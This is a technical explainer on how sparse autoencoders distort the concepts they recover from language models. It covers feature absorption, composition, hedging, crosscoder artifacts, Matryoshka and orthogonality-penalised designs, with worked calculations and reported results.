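Many people would prefer a third code, with one latent for "fruit" and one for what is distinctive about each child. It also reconstructs everything, but it needs k + 1 active latents, so its loss is λ higher than that of the code with one latent per child. Keeping the parent separate therefore never minimizes the loss, however small λ is.

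The formula predicted the switch between the two simple options to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings, but that check compares the same two costs used to derive the formula. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched within one latent of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m, families with higher predicted thresholds had directions that favored the parent less. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on families not used to design the measure. This evidence is fairly indirect, and Zhang and colleagues used a different measure at each layer, adopting both after finding that family size dominated their original one. Pushing the model along a parent direction also had no more effect than pushing it along a child direction.

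### Composition

Absorption occurs only when one concept implies, or nearly implies, another. *Composition*, in which one latent represents a combination of concepts, requires only a spare latent and concepts that sometimes occur together. The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* set out the argument.

Suppose "red" and "square" are each present on 20% of inputs, independently, so 4% of inputs contain both. With one latent for each concept, the expected L0 is 0.40. If we add a third latent for "red square" and the other two are inactive whenever it is active, the expected L0 falls to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, and the expected L1 falls to about 0.377. The reduction in L0 equals the probability that the two concepts occur together, so correlation increases the benefit of composition but isn't required for it.

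This doesn't contradict the argument about "sidewalktree". That theorem compares dictionaries of the same size and limits how many latents any one input may use. Here the dictionary has an extra latent, and the penalty depends on the average across inputs.

A latent used for "red square" could have represented a rare concept instead. If each active latent adds 0.2 to the loss, the "red square" latent lowers the average loss by 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 per input. Leaving out an orthogonal concept of strength 1 that occurs on a fraction q of inputs adds q to the error and lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.2q, a net increase of 0.8q. So "red square" would replace any such concept present on fewer than 1% of inputs.

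A bigger dictionary may not prevent combined latents. If red and square occur at many different relative strengths, no single combined latent fits them all, so the SAE can use the extra latents for several versions of "red square". The post uses this to explain *feature splitting*, in which larger SAEs have more specific latents. In SAEs from the AI company Anthropic, one with 512 latents had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while one with 16,384 had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the network's own concepts might be finer still. According to the post, the network may instead have separate concepts for "the" and for each subject, which the SAE combines into latents. Both accounts predict that latents become more specific as SAEs grow, so the latents alone can't show which is right.

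*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) supports the second account. In its example, "blue" and "square" latents in a small SAE combine into a "blue square" latent in a larger one. The researchers also trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents for the language model GPT-2. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 interpretable meta-latents. Earlier work of this kind, cited by Chanin and colleagues, broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would produce the last of these. Still, a meta-SAE has its own sparsity prior, which favors splitting each direction into a few parts whether or not the network uses them.

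### Is the combination really the wrong answer?

In toy models posted on LessWrong, every input had two attributes, such as color and shape, and each attribute had two possible values. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, with the two colors at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on these two-dimensional representations mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "red square".

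In the first version of the experiment, the color and the shape on each input had equal strength, so all the points lay on the two diagonals of a square. Readers objected that the SAE was given only these points, not the original axes. Anyone given only the points would choose the diagonals too, and the experimenters accepted this.

The objection is weaker for the second version, in which the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. The points fill the square evenly, and the color and shape axes are the only ones along which the coordinates are independent. The data therefore contain enough information to identify the true concepts, but the L1 penalty doesn't use it. At a point (x, y), the true code has an L1 penalty of |x| + |y|, which averages 1. The diagonal code has a penalty of √2 times the larger of |x| and |y|, which averages 0.94. The L0 penalty is nearly always the same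 for both codes, since nearly every point needs two latents in either one.

If 75% of inputs contain just one concept, the same calculation gives 0.63 for the true code and 0.77 for the diagonals. The SAEs found the true concepts more often in that case, but not reliably, so some of the failure must come from the difficulty of training rather than from the penalty.

A real network might also use the combinations. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". One relevant fact is whether the repeated name comes first or second. The paper's SAEs split this two-valued fact into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no clear common meaning. The latents were more alike across random seeds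 and training sets than chance would explain, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the split. In a toy version with two clusters of points, an SAE with many latents could reach a lower loss than an ideal one with two, even with unlimited data. The two-valued fact may not belong to the sparsest description of the network's state, so Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that the SAE failed.

That defense holds only if the sparsest description is the one worth having. Commenters on LessWrong have debated an imaginary network that draws animals using fifty settings, such as size, furriness and tail length. Every drawing uses all fifty, so an SAE might find sparse latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" and miss the settings the network actually uses. The reply was that a language model does a vast number of different things. A dictionary of limited size doesn't have room for a thousand animal latents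 when fifty shared ones would do, so the size limit may push the SAE back towards the shared settings.

### Concepts that look unique to one model

Sparsity can also mislead people about which model has a concept. A *crosscoder* is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, typically a base language model and the chat model trained from it. Each latent has one activation shared by both models and a separate decoder direction for each. A latent looks "chat-only", as if its concept arose during chat training, when its base direction has length zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most such latents in a standard crosscoder did not represent concepts that arose during chat training.

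The standard sparsity term multiplies each latent's activation f by the lengths of both its directions:

f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

This can produce false chat-only latents in two ways. In *complete shrinkage*, both models have the concept, but it is weaker in the base model. Suppose its strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, f is 1, and the penalty has weight 0.3. With squared error, the best length for each direction is its true strength minus 0.15, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction shrinks to 0.85 and the base direction shrinks to zero, so the latent looks chat-only.

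In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses two latents for one shared concept. A single shared latent with activation 1 and two directions of length 1 has a sparsity penalty of 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation 1, reconstruct the same activations with the same total penalty, even though twice as many latents are active. In an ordinary SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations, the penalty would be √2 for the shared latent and 2 for the pair, so sharing would give the lower loss. The artifact comes from using L1 and adding the two lengths.

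BatchTopK removes both causes. It puts no price on the length of a direction, and it counts the decoupled pair as two active latents.

To identify false cases, Minder and colleagues took each latent's chat direction and found the multiple of it that best helped explain the base model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They counted a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6. They also ran the same comparison on models with further training in medicine and in reasoning.

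| Further-trained model | L1: false / reported as unique | BatchTopK: false / reported as unique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 / 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 / 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 / 2,442 (49.5%) | 13 / 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 / 1,844 (58.1%) | 2 / 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 235 / 246 (95.5%) | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 / 59 (98.3%) | 0 / 0 |

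The low counts for BatchTopK are weaker evidence than they seem, because a method that reports very little will make few mistakes. A fairer comparison uses the 3,176 latents from each Gemma crosscoder that look most specific to the chat model. Of these, 301 BatchTopK latents but only 13 L1 latents met a strict standard of ratios below 0.2.

The researchers also added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. Using every latent, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap over the first nine words or word pieces scored in each reply, so the L1 crosscoder had captured as much of the difference between the models as the BatchTopK crosscoder. But ranking the L1 crosscoder's latents by how chat-specific they looked was useless for finding the ones that carried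 this difference. The same ranking worked for the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the top half of the 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%.

Some decoupled pairs reflect a real difference between the models. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. The two models may share such a concept but use it in different contexts.

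BatchTopK has a bias of its own, towards shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but the number that passed their tests did not increase. A latent that passes may still not represent a new concept, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model uses in new places.

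## What happens when there are too few latents for correlated concepts?

Absorption requires the child concept to have its own latent, and composition uses up a spare one. But language models seem to represent more concepts than even very large SAEs have latents for, so many concepts get no latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE mixes parts of these missing concepts into the latents for concepts that correlate with them, which they call *hedging*. Ideally, the SAE would leave the missing concepts out and represent the others well. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty.

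### Why a latent tilts

Suppose that concepts A and B have orthogonal directions of length 1, and that each has strength 1 when present. A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with B on 10%. B never occurs alone, and the other 60% of inputs contain neither. The SAE has a single latent and no biases. It is also *tied*, meaning that its encoder and decoder use the same direction l, which has length 1. Its reconstruction is

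x̂ = (l · x) l

If l points at A, the SAE reconstructs A perfectly and misses B completely. The squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when both are present, so it averages 0.100.

If l tilts towards B by an angle θ, the expected error becomes

E(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The average error is smallest when tan 2θ = 2/3, a tilt of 16.8 degrees, where it falls to about 0.070. At this tilt, the error when A is alone rises from 0 to 0.084, but the error when both concepts are present falls from 1 to 0.445.

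The tilt lowers the average error because squared error weights one large miss more heavily than several small ones. For small tilts, the error when A is alone grows with the square of the tilt, while the error when both are present falls in proportion to the tilt. So in this setup some tilt always lowers the error, however rarely A and B occur together. If A instead occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with B on 30%, the best tilt is 40.3 degrees, almost halfway to B.

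An L1 penalty does little to discourage the tilt. The tilt raises the expected L1 from 0.400 to 0.412, so with a penalty weight of 0.1 it adds about 0.001 to the penalty, while reducing the error by 0.030. The latent is active on the same 40% of inputs as before. The tilt is easy to overlook because the latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.957 with A.

### When a stronger L1 penalty helps

Most SAEs have biases and a separate encoder. Chanin and colleagues trained such SAEs, again with one latent, and varied how often B occurred with and without A. When A and B were independent, the latent learned A correctly, and the decoder bias learned B at a strength of 0.2, B's average. Because the bias already supplies this average on every input, adding B to the latent improves reconstruction only if B is more common with A than without it. If B is less common with A, subtracting B from the latent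 improves reconstruction.

| Relation between A and B | B's frequency when A is present | B's frequency when A is absent | What the A latent mixes in | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing | Not needed |
| B implies A | 20% | 0% | Some B | No |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Some B | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Some negative B | No |

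When A and B are positively correlated, B sometimes occurs without A, so a latent that tilts towards B also responds to B alone. This extra activity increases the L1 penalty. Hedging was clear with a penalty weight of 0.001 and disappeared with a weight of 0.1. If B only occurs with A, however, the tilt doesn't make the latent active on any more inputs. With negative correlation, subtracting B doesn't make the latent active more often either.

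Adding a second latent fixed both the positively and negatively correlated cases, even with a weak penalty, but if B implies A, it leads to absorption instead. Making an SAE wider therefore reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption.

### Measuring hedging in language models

In a language model, nobody knows which concepts an SAE is missing, so Chanin and colleagues looked at what happens when an SAE gets more latents. If an old latent contains part of a concept that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. Their measure, the *hedging degree*, works as follows:

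1. Train an SAE, make a copy, and add 64 new latents to the copy.
2. Train both versions further on the same text.
3. For each old latent, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions.
4. Measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and subtract the amount for 64 random directions.
5. Average over all the old latents.

They use decoder directions because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction alone.

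Among SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was far higher in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and none reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs had a higher hedging degree than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated concepts.

Adding 64 latents enlarges the smallest SAE by 50% but the largest by only 0.1%, so some of the decline with width may just reflect the new latents' smaller share of the total. The comparison with random directions also favors the hedging explanation. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so changes in old latents could line up with new latents more than with random directions even without hedging.

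One case gives more direct evidence. Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to respond to CSS style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets, lost the most of this new direction. This would be expected if the "rel" latent had also been representing CSS because CSS had no latent of its own.

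### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every concept and still be unable to use enough of them at once. In the 50-concept experiment from *Sparse but Wrong*, an average of 11 concepts were present at once, but only 5 latents could be active. The correct dictionary therefore had to leave out most of the concepts present. The trained SAE had a lower error because its latents also included parts of correlated concepts.

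In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five directions. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for the four concepts each also contained some of the fifth concept's direction, but none of each other's. When the correlation was −0.4, they contained a negative amount of the fifth direction. The SAEs with the lower L0 started training from the correct dictionary, so training must have moved them away from it.

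Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error in a simplified case, where the SAE is a tied TopK SAE without biases and the concepts have orthogonal directions. Suppose that on some inputs A's latent is active and B is present, but B's latent is not among the K largest. Let a and b be the strengths of A and B, and suppose we tilt A's latent slightly towards B, to A + εB (rescaled to length 1). The squared error falls by about 2abε on those inputs and rises by at most an amount proportional to ε² on all others, so the total error falls if ε is small enough.

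For example, if a = 1, b = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the error from these two concepts falls from 0.64 to about 0.49 on an input where B's latent is left out. On an input that contains A but not B, the error rises from 0 to only 0.01. The condition holds whenever some inputs contain more than K concepts.

The theorem predicts that A's latent will mix in a positive amount of B even if the two are uncorrelated, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. They probably differed from the prediction because they had biases, which can supply each concept's average, as in the one-latent experiments.

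Knowing that training will move away from the correct dictionary also doesn't tell us where it will end up. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 L1 SAEs on 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, including many parent-child pairs. None recovered the full set of concepts, and none had a latent that met the paper's definition of a merged pair. Instead, they reconstructed the data almost perfectly with codes 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. These SAEs had at least as many latents as concepts, so the experiment doesn't directly test hedging, but it shows that trained SAEs may not reach the solution a small calculation predicts.

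Setting L0 too low early in training can also leave latents wrong even after L0 is corrected. In the 50-concept experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually changed L0 to the correct value of 11 during training. The SAE learned the correct latents when L0 started at 20, but many latents were still wrong at the end of training when it started at 2.

The mixing also makes steering less predictable. Steering with a "dog" latent that contains parts of several correlated concepts pushes the model towards all of them at once, possibly in combinations that never occur in real text. With negative mixing, steering pushes the model away from unrelated concepts, and a concept like Harry Potter may have no meaningful opposite for the model to move towards.

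### Why better reconstruction can mislead

In the 50-concept experiment, the correct dictionary had a higher reconstruction error than the trained SAEs at every L0 below 11. Someone choosing between SAEs from the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary in that range, even though the latents of the trained SAEs with the lowest L0 barely resembled the true concepts.

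The same problem appears at a larger scale. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts, with correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but recovered the concepts poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the concepts best, despite poor reconstruction. Their latents reached an average F1 score of only about 0.88 as detectors of the concepts, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained with labels. The linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in this data, so nonlinear representation of the concepts can't explain the gap.

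Stronger correlations between the concepts improved reconstruction in every design except Matryoshka, while making latents slightly worse detectors. Hedging would produce this pattern, but the effect was small, and the researchers suspect that the hierarchies and interference between directions mattered more.

### Checking L0 by decoder similarity

Reconstruction error may not show whether L0 is too low, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. (Coherence is the largest value over all pairs.) If two latents for orthogonal concepts each contain some of the same third concept, their directions become more alike. For example, if each unit-length direction has a component of 0.3 along that concept, the cosine similarity between the two latents is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. Widespread mixing should therefore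 raise the average.

In the 50-concept experiment, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. When the SAE had only 25 latents, the average was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common concepts an input contains on average. The latents were still somewhat mixed at that L0 because the SAE was too narrow. So the check can find the best L0 for a given width, but it doesn't show that the resulting latents are clean.

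For real models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and compared the check with *sparse probing* on more than 100 tasks. Sparse probing tests how well a few latents can detect a labeled concept. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near the same point. The result for Llama 3.2 1B was similar. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they are too sparse by this check.

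The match with probing is useful evidence because probing doesn't assume that directions are orthogonal. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also found that a version of this probing suite was the most reliable of the SAE quality measures tested. But the match is loose. On layer 5 of Gemma, the average similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and its lowest point was in that range rather than at the bend near 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside probing where labels exist.

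A deeper limitation is that the concepts are orthogonal by design in both the main toy experiments and the proof that mixing raises the average. In that setting, any similarity between decoder directions is a sign of error. But if a network represents Spanish and Portuguese with directions whose cosine similarity is 0.5, the correct dictionary should have that similarity too, and it would score worse on the check as a result. One test did fit 50 concepts into 40 dimensions, which forces some overlap, and the average was still lowest near the true L0. But the overlaps were small and did not depend on which concepts were related.

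Averaging makes this less serious. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of decoder directions, so a few thousand genuinely similar pairs would hardly change the average. For the same reason, the check would not detect mixing confined to a few groups of latents.

### Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE to prevent absorption. Like the Russian dolls it takes its name from, it contains smaller versions of itself. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents, and training required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every level:

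L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (There is also the usual term for reviving inactive latents.)

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes much later. In an ordinary SAE, the "short" latent can take over the S direction without increasing reconstruction error. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest level doesn't include the "short" latent, so its error rises if the "starts with S" latent is inactive. The early latents therefore tend to represent general concepts and stay active on special cases of those concepts.

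With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It also needed only one latent per first letter on average, instead of three. But it explained less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. The design is now widely used. For example, the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models have a Matryoshka loss, as described in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

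But the smallest level is itself a very narrow SAE, so it also hedges. If it has a latent for A and none for B, its error is lower when A's latent tilts towards B, as in the one-latent example. The larger levels use the same latent, so they have the same tilt. *SAE++* (2026), which proposes a competing design, includes a related theorem that an error in an early latent's direction counts again at every level that contains the latent.

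Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption by giving each level's loss its own weight β. A weight of zero on all the inner levels gives an ordinary SAE, which has the absorption problem, and equal weights give a standard Matryoshka SAE. Hedging adds some of the child concept to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so an intermediate weight might make the two effects cancel. In a test with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect latents.

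This makes two errors, hedging and absorption, cancel out without removing the cause of either. It worked well partly because the children were equally common. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight suited them all. Even at the best weight, 0.17, the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and was slightly absorbed by the rarest. Chanin and colleagues suggest that learning a separate weight for each latent might work better.

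They also tried rebalancing on Gemma 2 2B, with five levels and ten training runs per setting. The best results came from giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest level counted about a third as much as the full SAE. This setting beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at sparse probing, at keeping general concepts in a single latent, and on *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), which tests whether removing a few latents affects one concept without affecting others. Absorption remained low. Scores on a related test, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), were better with higher weights on the inner levels.

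Neither the TPP result nor its disagreement with SCR deserves much weight. Chanin later found that both scores can get worse as an SAE trains, and advised against using either to evaluate SAEs. This also affects Bussmann and colleagues' claim that Matryoshka latents isolate concepts better, which relied heavily on these two tests. The probing results are better support for rebalancing, although the later audit found that when similar Matryoshka SAEs were compared on single-latent probing, the one that scored best often changed with the training seed. The ten runs per setting make this less of a concern here.

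## Do orthogonality penalties clean up features or distort them?

A more direct way to fight absorption than the Matryoshka design is to penalize latents for pointing in similar directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added a penalty of this kind to a BatchTopK SAE. Each training step has three extra operations:

1. Divide the latents at random into equal chunks. The main experiment used 8 chunks of 8,192 latents.
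2. For each latent, find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any other direction in its chunk.
3. Square these values, average them over all latents, and add the result to the loss with a weight of 0.25.

The chunks keep the compute proportional to the number of latents instead of its square. Any two latents share a chunk in about one step out of eight, so similar pairs are still penalized often. The penalty uses the signed cosine, so it doesn't penalize opposite directions.

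### Why similar directions can be a symptom

In the earlier parent-and-child example, the true directions p and c are orthogonal. The absorbing dictionary uses p and a rescaled p + c, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for the absorbing dictionary and 0 for the true one. Absorption lowers the expected L1 by only 0.029, so with the penalty it lowers the total loss only if the sparsity weight is more than 17 times the orthogonality weight. Composition causes the same overlap. If "red" and "square" are orthogonal, a "red square" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

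An L1 SAE with this penalty would still show slight absorption. If the child's direction is c + δp, rescaled to length 1, a small δ lowers the expected L1 by about 0.05δ and raises the squared cosine by only about δ². With equal weights on the two terms, the loss is lowest near δ = 0.025.

Absorption in a language model may also be hard to detect from the angles between directions. The "short" latent that absorbed "starts with S" in Gemma 2 2B had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for that letter. The square of that is 0.014, so a penalty on this overlap would be very small. The overlap argument probably doesn't explain everything the penalty does in practice.

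### Results on Gemma and Llama

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 70, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption and 15% less composition than a BatchTopK SAE, and explained slightly less of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 20 of two models, again with an L0 of 70:

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Average similarity to nearest latent | Composition | Absorption |
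|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

The Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, but OrtSAE gave up much less reconstruction quality.

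The absorption result is the most convincing because its test relies on labeled words, not on the angles that the penalty changes. The composition score is partly circular. It measures how well a meta-SAE can rebuild the decoder directions from a smaller set of shared directions, using four at a time. Nearly orthogonal directions are hard to rebuild this way whatever they represent, so random directions would also score well.

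The team also reports that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features. This is based on 9% of OrtSAE's latents having a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every latent in a BatchTopK SAE, compared with 1.5% for BatchTopK latents. Even random directions would have a nearest match of around 0.09, so these latents are certainly different from the BatchTopK SAE's, but that doesn't make them correct.

Scores on tests of usefulness changed little. Sparse probing and RAVEL scores were about the same as with the other designs. RAVEL tests whether one can edit one attribute of, say, a city without changing others. The score for removing spurious correlations rose by 6%, but it is one of the two scores that Chanin later advised against using, based on an audit. If the penalty had repaired or ruined a large share of the concepts people label, the probing scores should have changed.

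In one example of the penalty's effect, the BatchTopK SAE had a latent that was active only on the word "Queen". Its direction was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. If Gemma represents royalty as a separate concept, the BatchTopK latent had absorbed it and OrtSAE correctly separated the two. But if "Queen" and other royal words merely have similar directions, OrtSAE has added a part that the network doesn't use.

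### Two concepts that really are 60 degrees apart

Suppose a network represents Spanish and Portuguese with directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.5). The two languages never occur together, and each occurs equally often with strength 1. The SAE has one latent for each language but can use only one at a time, and it always chooses the latent and activation that best reconstruct the input. Its decoder directions have length 1, and no other latents are nearby.

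The correct dictionary has no reconstruction error, but its penalty is 0.5² = 0.25. Now turn both decoder directions away from each other by an angle θ. With a weight γ on the penalty, the loss becomes

sin²θ + γ cos²(60° + 2θ)

For small θ in radians, this is approximately

θ² + γ(0.25 − 1.73θ)

The error grows with the square of θ, while the penalty falls in proportion to θ. Some turning therefore always lowers the loss, however small γ is, and the correct dictionary is never the best one. With γ = 0.1, each direction ends up 4 degrees off and the error is 0.5% of the activation's squared length. With γ = 1, they are 12 degrees off and the error is 4.4%. As γ grows further, the two decoder directions approach a right angle, with each 15 degrees off and an error of 6.7%. (These weights aren't comparable with OrtSAE's 0.25, because the balance also depends on the scale of the activations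 and the number of latents.)

The penalty distorts rare concepts more, because a concept adds to the reconstruction error only when it occurs, while the penalty applies equally to every latent. If Spanish and Portuguese each occur on 5% of inputs and the rest contain neither, a penalty weight of 0.1 turns their latents by 12 degrees instead of 4. If Spanish is ten times as common as Portuguese, making the two latents orthogonal with the least error turns the Spanish latent by about 2 degrees and the Portuguese latent by about 28, which gives a 21% error on Portuguese text.

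An SAE that can use two latents at once could avoid the error, but its activations would be misleading about which concepts are present. At full orthogonality, it reconstructs Spanish exactly as 0.97 times the Spanish latent plus 0.26 times the Portuguese one, so someone reading the activations would conclude that every Spanish sentence contains some Portuguese. With a spare latent, the SAE could represent each language as a shared part, with activation 0.87, plus a distinctive part, with activation 0.5. This resembles what OrtSAE did to "Queen".

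In theory, the penalty helps because sparse codes are easier to identify uniquely when coherence is low. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow this. In the example above, however, the penalty would give a unique code in the wrong dictionary.

### Do networks store related concepts at acute angles?

The 60-degree example matters only if networks have such pairs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that interference can help when concepts are correlated, so the usual account of superposition is incomplete in that case. The usual account gives a reason to doubt that networks have such pairs, because it holds that overlap causes interference and that a network should therefore keep directions as far apart as it can.

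If two words always occur together, a network that must store both in one dimension can still recover them exactly. When both words have the same direction with length 0.71, each contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's, so both come out at 1. The squared lengths add up to 1, compared with 2 for two orthogonal directions of length 1. Many networks are trained with *weight decay*, which penalizes large weights and so gives the overlapping solution a further advantage.

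The researchers tested this on real text by recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. They trained a small autoencoder to compress this record into far fewer numbers and then reconstruct it, using ReLU and a negative bias to suppress false positives. With 200 dimensions, word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay restored them.

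The overlap lets surrounding words help the network reconstruct "Beatles". When the network received "Beatles" alone, it reconstructed the word very poorly. It did much better in real passages, because words such as the band members' surnames contributed. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. Similarly, "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas".

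The angles also depended on the network's number of dimensions. As it grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while Roman numerals still overlapped. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues behaved similarly. So the angle between two concepts can change even when their correlation stays the same, and a method can't assume it in advance.

Correlations in the data can also determine which concepts end up close together. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the pattern of cosine similarities between class directions across ten separately trained networks. With six classes in two dimensions, the networks' patterns had an average correlation of 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when they were correlated across all classes. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.80. So when inputs are correlated, much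 of the overlap is a repeatable result of training, and a penalty that removes it also removes information about the network.

These are small networks, and none of them processes language as a large model does. Researchers have also found clusters of related latents in language models, but those latents come from SAEs, so absorption could explain some of their closeness. Hierarchies such as "mammal" and "animal" are a separate reason to expect acute angles. None of this shows how common such pairs are in a large model.

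OrtSAE leaves little room for overlapping latents. On layer 20 of Gemma, its latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.112 to their nearest neighbors, against about 0.09 for random directions. Only about 5% of latents could have a neighbor within 60 degrees (a similarity of at least 0.5) if the rest were as far apart as random directions. The network's own features may overlap that rarely, but the penalty would push latents apart whether or not they did.

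### Changing the model to fit the dictionary

An orthogonality penalty has a different purpose if the aim is to edit a model. As explained earlier, raising one concept also changes the reading for any concept whose direction overlaps with it. Miller and colleagues turned this into a bound on how far an edit's actual effect can differ from its ideal effect, in which only the chosen concept changes. They measured the difference as the squared distance between the two sets of output probabilities. Averaged over N latents, it is at most

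½‖A‖² ( E‖(G − I)Z‖² + δ²(N − 1)μ₂ )

Z holds the concept values, A describes how they determine the model's output scores, and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector. G contains the dot products between all pairs of directions, I is the identity matrix, and δ is the size of the edit. μ₂ is the average squared cosine similarity between different directions. The first term is the interference present before the edit, and the second is the interference the edit adds.

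Reducing overlap therefore lowers the bound on the damage, but only up to a point. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, (N − 1)μ₂ is about 28.4 if the directions are random, and it cannot fall below 27.4 because of the averaged version of the Welch bound. By this measure, a penalty can remove the extra overlap that a trained SAE has, but can hardly improve on random directions.

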